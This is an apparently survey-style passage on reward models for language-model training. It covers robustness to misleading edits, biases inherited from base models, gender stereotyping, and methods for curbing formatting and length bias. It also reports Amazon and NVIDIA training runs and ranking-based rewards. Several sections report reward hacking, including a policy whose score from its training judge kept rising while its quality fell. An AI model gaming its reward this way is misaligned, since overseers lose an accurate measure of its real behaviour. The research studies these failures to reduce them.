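*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) changed RewardBench items in 28 ways that should not change which response is better. Some imitate ordinary noise, such as paraphrases and typos. Others are deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" after every line of correct code and "# good" after every line of wrong code.

All ten of the leading reward models tested, including three generative ones, became less accurate. Swapping the answer formats of correct and incorrect maths solutions could cut accuracy from above 95% to 73%, which suggests that the models relied partly on the format. The most accurate of the seven scalar models lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

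To make a reward model more consistent, the team had Llama 3 70B paraphrase the responses in HelpSteer2 and penalised differences between the two scores. If $s$ is the human rating, $r$ the score of the original response and $\tilde r$ the score of its paraphrase, the loss is

$$\text{loss}=(r-s)^2+\alpha\,(r-\tilde r)^2$$

The team set $\alpha$ to 10. With a rating of 3.0 and scores of 3.2 and 2.7, the first term is 0.04 and the consistency penalty is 2.5, so the penalty dominates. The next table shows accuracy on the original and changed items.

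| Category | Standard, original | Standard, changed | With penalty, original | With penalty, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 78.3 | 90.5 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 | 54.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 75.3 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 65.9 | 84.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty improved accuracy on changed items in three categories, even though the model had trained only on paraphrases and most of the changes were not paraphrases. It also lowered accuracy on the original items in every category, by 1.7 to 5.7 points, so a developer choosing between the two models by RewardBench score would pick the less consistent one.

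### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model and can keep some of that model's preferences. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) looked for such preferences in ten leading reward models built from Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to 54 prompts, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the prompts asked about the worst thing instead.

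The team then compared how the models ranked words that psychologists had sorted by two values, agency and communion. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing.

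These differences were medium-sized (0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations) and only relative. Among the ten highest-scoring tokens, Llama-based models had on average 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, while Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words. The families also differed on authority, loyalty and sanctity on a second word list, but these differences did not reverse for the negative prompts, so they may reflect a general tendency to score certain words highly.

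To find the source, Christian and colleagues compared the language models themselves, before any reward training. If Gemma gives a token probability $p$ and Llama gives it $q$, their measure is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q-\log p)$$

The first factor keeps tokens that are very unlikely under both models from dominating the result. The second is the implicit reward from DPO, calculated as if Llama were a trained version of Gemma. For example, probabilities of 0.1 and 0.3 give 0.2 × 1.10 = 0.22. Out of about 85,500 tokens, "Freedom" had the highest value and "Love" the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models of different sizes.

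The team also trained new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma with identical data and settings. With 77,000 Skywork pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset, more data reduced the gap. The team estimated that mitigating it takes about 100,000 pairs.

More data did not always remove the difference. Reward models built from Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both other families after training on 100,000 pairs. Another group trained a Llama-based and a Gemma-based model on more than 630,000 pairs, and a large gap remained between the two. That group's method preserves the base model's ability to generate text, and may also preserve its values.

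### Stereotypes and pronouns

Ghazaryan and Dönmez tested whether strong reward models also avoid social bias. They converted existing datasets into pairs to test 27 models, 16 of them dedicated reward models and 11 DPO-trained policies. They examined five reward models in detail: Skywork's 8B v0.2, ArmoRM, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, InternLM2-7B-Reward and Eurus-RM-7B.

For safety, moral norms and ethical reasoning, the datasets mark one response as correct, so the researchers measured accuracy. For stereotypes, they used StereoSet, which continues a short context with either a stereotype or its opposite. The table shows how often Skywork's model scored the anti-stereotypical sentence higher, as calculated from the published log-odds.

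| Subject | Pairs | Anti-stereotypical sentence scored higher (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 242 | 36 |
| Profession | 827 | 42 |
| Race | 976 | 57 |
| Religion | 78 | 60 |
| All | 2,123 | 49 |

The overall figure looks neutral only because opposite preferences cancel out. All five models favoured gender stereotypes to some degree. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 had a statistically significant preference for gender stereotypes and none had a significant preference against them.

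In another test, WinoGender, the two sentences in each pair differ only in a pronoun. Skywork's model scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65%. ArmoRM had almost no overall preference, yet on StereoSet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes of the five models. Both results are possible because a model that scored "he" higher for engineers and "she" higher for nurses could follow the stereotype and still be neutral on average.

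A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also favor irrelevant text. When a relevant but stereotypical sentence was paired with an unrelated one, four of the models chose the stereotypical sentence in 87% to 95% of pairs, while InternLM2-7B-Reward chose the unrelated sentence in 56%. But InternLM2-7B-Reward behaved like the other four when the prompt explicitly instructed it to continue the text, and it lost its overall preference for anti-stereotypical sentences.

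Higher RewardBench scores were associated with higher accuracy and less racial and religious stereotyping, but not with less gender bias. Across the 24 models with published scores, the rank correlation was 0.80 with accuracy on the three datasets that have right answers, 0.56 with avoiding racial stereotypes and 0.52 with avoiding religious ones. It was −0.37 for avoiding gender stereotypes and −0.09 for the size of the gender preference on WinoGender, neither of which is statistically significant. RewardBench has few items on social bias, so a model can rank at the top without learning to avoid it. The correlations for race and religion disappeared among models built on the same base model, which suggests that the base model matters more than the benchmark score.

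### Switching off formatting features

Some researchers have tried to change how a reward model computes its score instead of collecting better pairs. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses sparse autoencoders, separate networks that convert a language model's internal vector into a long list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstruct the vector from that list. Setting a feature to zero before the reconstruction removes its effect.

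The team had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers, each in Markdown and in plain text with the same wording. It looked for features that were consistently stronger in the Markdown versions and selected ten from the first ten layers. Such features respond to bold text, list markers, headings and code blocks. The team then set these ten features to zero whenever the reward model scored a response, without any retraining.

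| Reward model and treatment | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 8B, unchanged | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 70.3 |
| Skywork 8B, ten features off | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 71.5 |
| Skywork 8B, average formatting difference subtracted | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 | 52.1 |
| Tulu 3 8B, unchanged | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 66.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B, its own ten features off | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 | 68.1 |
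| Tulu 3 8B, Skywork's ten features off | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 60.0 |

Across six Llama-based reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on hard comparisons and fell by 5.1 points on easy ones and 1.0 on normal ones. Some loss on the easy comparisons is expected, since formatting no longer helps the correct answer. Skywork's model still scored 27 points higher on easy comparisons than on hard ones, so much of its style bias remained. The selected features represent Markdown, but RM-Bench's hard comparisons also differ in length.

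The other rows show that a repair can overcorrect. Subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain text made Skywork's model favour the plainer answer, even when that answer was wrong. Reusing Skywork's features on the Tulu model raised its hard score above 60 but lowered its average by 6.5 points. Sun and colleagues also tried Skywork's features on four other reward models. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose for all four, but the average rose only for URM, from 70.5 to 71.1, and fell for the other three. The method also needs an existing autoencoder for the base model.

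### Scores built from non-negative factors

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, changed the reward model's output layer. An ordinary output layer can combine thousands of positive and negative contributions. Theirs computes a set of factors $\theta_k$ for each response and multiplies them by weights $\Phi_k$ that are the same for all responses:

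$$r=\sum_k \theta_k\,\Phi_k,\qquad \theta_k\ge 0,\ \Phi_k\ge 0$$

The method is Bayesian because training learns a probability distribution for each factor and weight. A penalty favours distributions in which most values are close to zero. If a factor mainly tracks length and doesn't help predict preferences across the dataset, its weight should shrink. For example, factors of 2, 1 and 3 with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0 give a reward of 2.5, and the third factor has no effect.

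The team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 pairs. On RM-Bench's hard comparisons, the correlation between a response's length and its score fell from 0.488 with the ordinary Bradley-Terry layer to 0.123 with the new one. Accuracy on easy comparisons rose from 76.4% to 82.9%, but the reported average implies that accuracy on hard ones rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, so the gap widened. The correlation covers responses to many prompts, so it can fall while the model still favours the more elaborate of two answers to the same prompt.

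### From biased scores to a biased policy

Theory predicts that training can greatly magnify a small bias. With a KL penalty of strength $\lambda$, the policy that best balances reward against drift from the starting model gives a response the probability

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

Suppose a policy uses lists in half of its responses, and the reward model adds 0.1 points for a list regardless of content. With $\lambda=0.05$, the odds of a list increase by a factor of $e^2$, or 7.4, and the share of responses with lists rises to 88%. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, but it still shifts the policy toward lists.

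Wu and colleagues used their standard and paraphrase-trained reward models to choose the best of 64 responses, and fine-tuned a policy on responses chosen this way. A Llama judge preferred the results from the paraphrase-trained model in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%. The same Llama model had written the training paraphrases. The experiment shows that a more consistent reward model can improve the output, but it does not identify which of the 28 weaknesses had been harmful.

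Duan and colleagues trained two policies with PPO, using an 8B version of their reward model. They reported average gains of 12.2 and 6.6 points across eight tests, but the paper's individual scores average out to gains of 7.5 and 0.2. Two-thirds of the 7.5-point gain came from one trivia test, where accuracy rose from 32.6% to 72.0%. For the second policy, four of the five rival methods had higher averages. The first policy also won 50% of comparisons with its original version on Arena Hard and lost 22%, but this doesn't show how much of the improvement came from removing bias.

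NVIDIA's policy also provides indirect evidence about style. Its answers became 27% longer after training with Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which has the largest style effect in the first table. The extra length can't be attributed to the bias without a second policy, trained on a less biased reward model, for comparison.

The effect of inherited values and social bias on policies has only been inferred. Christian and colleagues did not train a policy, and based their conclusion on the highest-scoring tokens, which training should make more likely. Ghazaryan and Dönmez also tested only scores, as did Sun and colleagues with SteerRM. Malik and colleagues recommend using the same base model for the reward model and the policy in PPO. Inherited values could matter most in that case, because the policy would start with the same preference that the reward model strengthens.

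## December 2025 to October 2026: Open reward models in full training runs

Most of the experiments that tested reward models by training a policy used small policies and a single training stage. Between December 2025 and September 2026, NVIDIA and Amazon described complete training programmes in which an open reward model supplied the reward for one or more stages. Two research groups also ran smaller, controlled experiments on how to use generative judges in training.

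### Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a language model of the same name from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model with 106 billion weights that uses 12 billion of them for each token. After supervised fine-tuning, Amazon ran six stages of reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction-following and three kinds of tool use. The team left RLHF until last because it considered that reward the easiest to exploit and wanted to limit the policy's exposure to it. RLHF was meant to shorten answers, which had grown longer without becoming more useful, and to discourage harmful or incoherent ones.

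Amazon used Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B as the reward model because it is open, so others could use it to repeat the run. Skywork's Llama-based version is also open and scores higher on benchmarks, but Amazon's team did not compare the two.

The team considered prompts from three public preference datasets and first scored the published responses with the reward model.

| Dataset | Prompts before filtering | After filtering | Average score, chosen | Average score, rejected | Average tokens, chosen |
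|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 84,402 | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 1,055 |
| HelpSteer3 | 38,459 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 439 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | 112,052 | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 79 |

The reward model separated chosen from rejected responses most clearly on HelpSteer3, but training on its prompts raised the reward slowly and made the policy worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model could not reliably score responses to such complex requests. They had the same trouble with prompts that set detailed constraints or required tools.

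Training on all the HH-RLHF prompts also made the policy worse, most visibly at coding and instruction-following. The team then dropped the roughly one-third of prompts whose published responses were missing, empty or otherwise defective, and used the rest for the final run. Why this should help is unclear, since the policy writes its own responses and never sees the published ones, but defective responses may be a sign of defective prompts. The team did not report how much worse the policy became, or any trial with the Arena prompts.

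A length penalty lowered the reward of overlong responses in proportion to their length, but only if the reward was positive. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so this cutoff is arbitrary. If a reward model gives mostly negative scores to responses to some kind of prompt, as this one did to the published HH-RLHF responses, long answers to those prompts go unpenalized.

The team trained with GRPO and kept the version from iteration 29. It measured the effect on the two parts of Arena-Hard v2, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge. The last column shows results for the original developer's chat version of the same base model.

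| Arena-Hard v2 | Before RLHF | After RLHF | Official GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 | 55.0 |
| Creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 | 60.3 |

On hard prompts, Rufus-Air led the official version by 28 points before RLHF, and RLHF added another six. RLHF produced a larger gain in creative writing, but it closed only two-thirds of the gap to the official version. The team also tracked the reward model's score on Arena-Hard prompts during training, so those prompts may have influenced the choice of iteration 29.

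Other abilities changed little in the run's own checks. Accuracy on IFBench, a test of instruction-following, rose from 80.0% to 80.7%, and scores on two years of the AIME math competition changed by at most 1.25 points. These checks did not include coding, the ability that the unfiltered prompts had damaged. Between the coding-agent stage and the finished model, the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, fell from 67.8 to 65.6, while the score on Terminal-Bench, another coding test, rose from 40.2 to 42.7. The model was also trained on web search in that interval, so neither change can be attributed to RLHF.

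### Turning comparisons into rewards

Skywork's model gives each response a score, which GRPO can use directly. A judge that compares responses in pairs needs an extra step before GRPO can use its output. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a model with 31.6 billion weights, describes one way to do this. The judge, which NVIDIA released, has 235 billion weights and was trained with reinforcement learning on HelpSteer3 and other preference data.

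The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgements, so NVIDIA arranges the responses in a circle and compares each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16 judgements. Each response appears once in first position and once in second, to reduce the effect of order.

In each comparison, the judge rates both responses for helpfulness from 1 to 5. It also gives a ranking score $s_r$ from 1 (the first response is far better) to 6 (the second is far better). If the two helpfulness ratings are equal, the first response gains $3.5-s_r$ and the second gains $s_r-3.5$. A response's base reward is the average of its ratings from the two comparisons.

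The following invented example has four responses.

| Comparison | First rating | Second rating | After tie-break |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 4 | 3 | 4 and 3 |
| B with C | 3 | 3 | 3.5 and 2.5 (ranking score 3) |
| C with D | 2 | 4 | 2 and 4 |
| D with A | 4 | 5 | 4 and 5 |

A's base reward is the average of 4 and 5, or 4.5. B gets 3.25, C gets 2.25 and D gets 4.0.

When NVIDIA trained on base rewards alone, responses quickly grew longer. Most of the extra text was in the policy's reasoning, which the judge never saw. NVIDIA therefore did not consider this reward hacking, but the prompts rarely needed so much reasoning. It added a correction that compares lengths within the group. For a response of length $\ell$,

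$$w=1-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

so the shortest response gets 1 and the longest gets 0. Subtracting the group's average $w$ makes the corrections add up to zero. NVIDIA calculates this separately for the reasoning and the answer, multiplies each result by 0.5 and adds both to the base reward.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base reward | 4.5 | 3.25 | 2.25 | 4.0 |
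| Tokens of reasoning | 3,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens in the answer | 600 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Correction for reasoning | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | +0.25 |
| Correction for answer | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Reward | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.25 | 4.25 |

D now has a higher reward than A, although the judge ranked A above D when it compared them. GRPO normalises the four rewards to 0.65, 0, −1.62 and 0.97, so the policy learns most strongly to avoid responses like C and to write more like D.

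The response with the shortest reasoning also gets a bonus of 0.5, as does the one with the shortest answer, but in each case only if its base reward reaches the group's 80th percentile. In the example, D has the shortest reasoning and B the shortest answer, but only A reaches the threshold, so no response gets a bonus. This condition keeps the policy from earning the bonus with short, poor answers. NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

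Comparing only neighbours in the circle saves computation, but a response's reward then depends on where it is placed. In the example, the judge never compares A with C or B with D. If the judge rates a mediocre response more generously beside a bad one, that placement raises its reward.

Nemotron-Cascade 2, which NVIDIA trained from the same base model as Nano, avoids this by comparing all 120 pairs. It combines the ratings and controls length in the same way. Its RLHF stage lasted only about 30 steps, with a KL penalty to protect other abilities. For the larger Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA used an approach similar to Nano's, but with a judge that also takes written principles. This let NVIDIA steer Super's behavior on subjects such as safety and its own identity. NVIDIA used the judge while also training Super on tasks with checkable answers, and again in a separate RLHF stage.

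### Counting wins instead of averaging ratings

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested another way of turning comparisons into rewards while keeping the policy and preference data fixed. Earlier methods often used the judge's probability that a response was better than a reference. But after a judge reasons in writing, that probability is usually close to 0 or 1, so many responses get almost the same reward even if their quality differs. In a related test with a judge that rated one response at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9.

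Their method, ranking-based reward construction, uses only the verdicts. In one version, the judge compares every pair of sampled responses and each response earns 0.1 for every win. If the judge ranks the four responses above in the order A, D, B, C, they get 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Verdicts can form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In some runs, the researchers resolved cycles by asking for eight verdicts per pair and giving priority to the preferences with the largest majorities.

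They argue that the number of wins reflects how much better one response is than another. But a consistent ranking of four responses always gives 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, whether the responses are nearly equal or very different. The second version of the method can preserve more of this information. It compares each response with a fixed set of "anchor" responses from a reference policy, so four similar responses can all beat the same number of anchors.

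For the main comparison, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with reward models built from the same Llama model and the HelpSteer3 dataset. The policy generated reasoning before answering.

| Source of reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH500 | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, fine-tuning only | 27.4 | 6.4 | 38.8 | not given |
| Scalar reward model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 42.0 | 8.2 |
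| Judge, probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 10.5 |
| Judge, wins against other samples | 38.7 | 9.0 | 46.4 | 13.2 |
| Judge, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 47.8 | 10.6 |
| Judge, anchors and eight votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 48.6 | 11.8 |

Changing how the judge's verdicts became rewards raised the AlpacaEval score by up to 5.5 points, more than twice the difference between the scalar model and the probability method. More computation does not explain the gain, because in a test with smaller judges the probability method reached at most 32.8 even with as many judgements as the ranking methods, which reached 36.4 and 35.8. The anchor method also beat the probability method, 34.5 to 30.9, when Qwen2.5-7B was the policy.

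The comparison with the scalar model is less fair because the generative judge also learned from the annotators' written reasons. The team used AlpacaEval's procedure to choose the best checkpoint of each run, so the gains on the other tests are better evidence that the method generalises. Using anchors reduces the number of comparisons only when there are few anchors. The main experiments used eight responses and eight anchors, which takes 64 comparisons, whereas comparing the eight responses with one another takes 28.

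### A better judge and a worse policy

Those results come from the best checkpoint of each run. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) followed policies throughout training on a creative writing task to see when they stopped improving.

The researchers first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit. It agreed with readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs. This reference model labelled the training data for smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and later rated the policies. The researchers trained some judges to give only a verdict, using supervised fine-tuning, and others to reason first, using GRPO. At every size, the judges that reasoned first agreed with the reference model more often.

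The researchers then used each judge to train policies through online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of stories for the judge to label. They rated the policy every ten steps on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The table shows the highest rating a 4B policy reached with each kind of 4B judge.

| Judge | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons first | 542 | 803 |
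| Gives only a verdict | 476 | 961 |

Training the judge helped in both cases, but the policy trained with the reasoning judge did not keep its gain. Its Elo rating from the reference model peaked at 803 around step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, which implies that the earlier version would win about 85% of comparisons with the later one. Over the same period, its rating from the judge it was trained with rose from 1,808 to 1,972. This pattern fits over-optimisation, at least by the reference model's standard.

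At step 460, the policy with the untrained reasoning judge was ahead, at 542 against 501. That reversal is weak evidence because the same policy was behind at step 450, at 414 against 577. The decline from 803 is much larger than these fluctuations.

Across eight combinations of policy and judge size, verdict-only judges produced the higher peak in seven, by an average of 126 points over all eight. Policies trained with them also lost less between peak and end, 60 points on average against 130. Larger judges helped even when they were already bigger than the policy. With a 4B policy, the peak rose from 1,488 with a 4B verdict-only judge to 1,719 with a 14B one. (These ratings come from a separate Elo calculation and can't be compared with those in the table.)

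A judge can also be trained for too long. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points during its training. The version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3% accuracy. This result comes from a single series of runs, so it doesn't show where training should stop in general.

The advantage of verdict-only judges depends heavily on the reference model, which also gives only a verdict and belongs to the same Qwen3 family, so it may share preferences with the judges most like it. When a different Qwen3 model compared stories from the best checkpoints, it chose the verdict-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is consistent with no difference. In one of the two settings checked, 94% of the verdict-only policy's stories had the same opening line, yet the reference model still gave a high rating. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently,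 so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

### What differs from run to run

The Amazon and NVIDIA runs extend the earlier tests to much larger programmes. Malik and colleagues had found that PPO worked poorly when the policy and reward model had different lineages. Rufus-Air, however, improved with a reward model from another family, and so did Nemotron-Cascade 2 with a judge from Qwen. These runs used GRPO and did not test a reward model related to the policy, so a matched one might have done better.

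Rufus-Air has scores from before and after its RLHF stage, but for only one reward model. The gain could depend on Skywork's scores, the short HH-RLHF prompts, the length penalty or the early stop. Comparing Rufus-Air with Nano would not show which, because almost everything differs between the two, including the judge model used in the test (GPT-4.1 for Nano).

Nano and Nemotron-Cascade 2 are more similar, with the same base model and similar judges. Cascade 2 does better on nearly all of NVIDIA's tests, but it also had different fine-tuning data and training stages, so the improvement cannot be attributed to comparing all 120 pairs.

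In Cascade 2, the judge's preferences could reach the policy before its own RLHF stage began, because one of the three teacher models used for distillation had gone through RLHF. Distillation trains the policy to match the teachers' token probabilities. In one comparison, 160 steps of RLHF raised the creative-writing score on Arena-Hard v2 from 40.6 to 71.2, while distillation reached 71.0 in 52 steps.

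Repeating Amazon's final stage on the same prompts, first with Skywork's Llama-based model and then with NVIDIA's judge, would be a good way to separate these causes. It would show how much the choice of reward model matters in a full training programme. The stage suits this test because it lasted only 29 iterations and the team had a fixed checkpoint from just before it.
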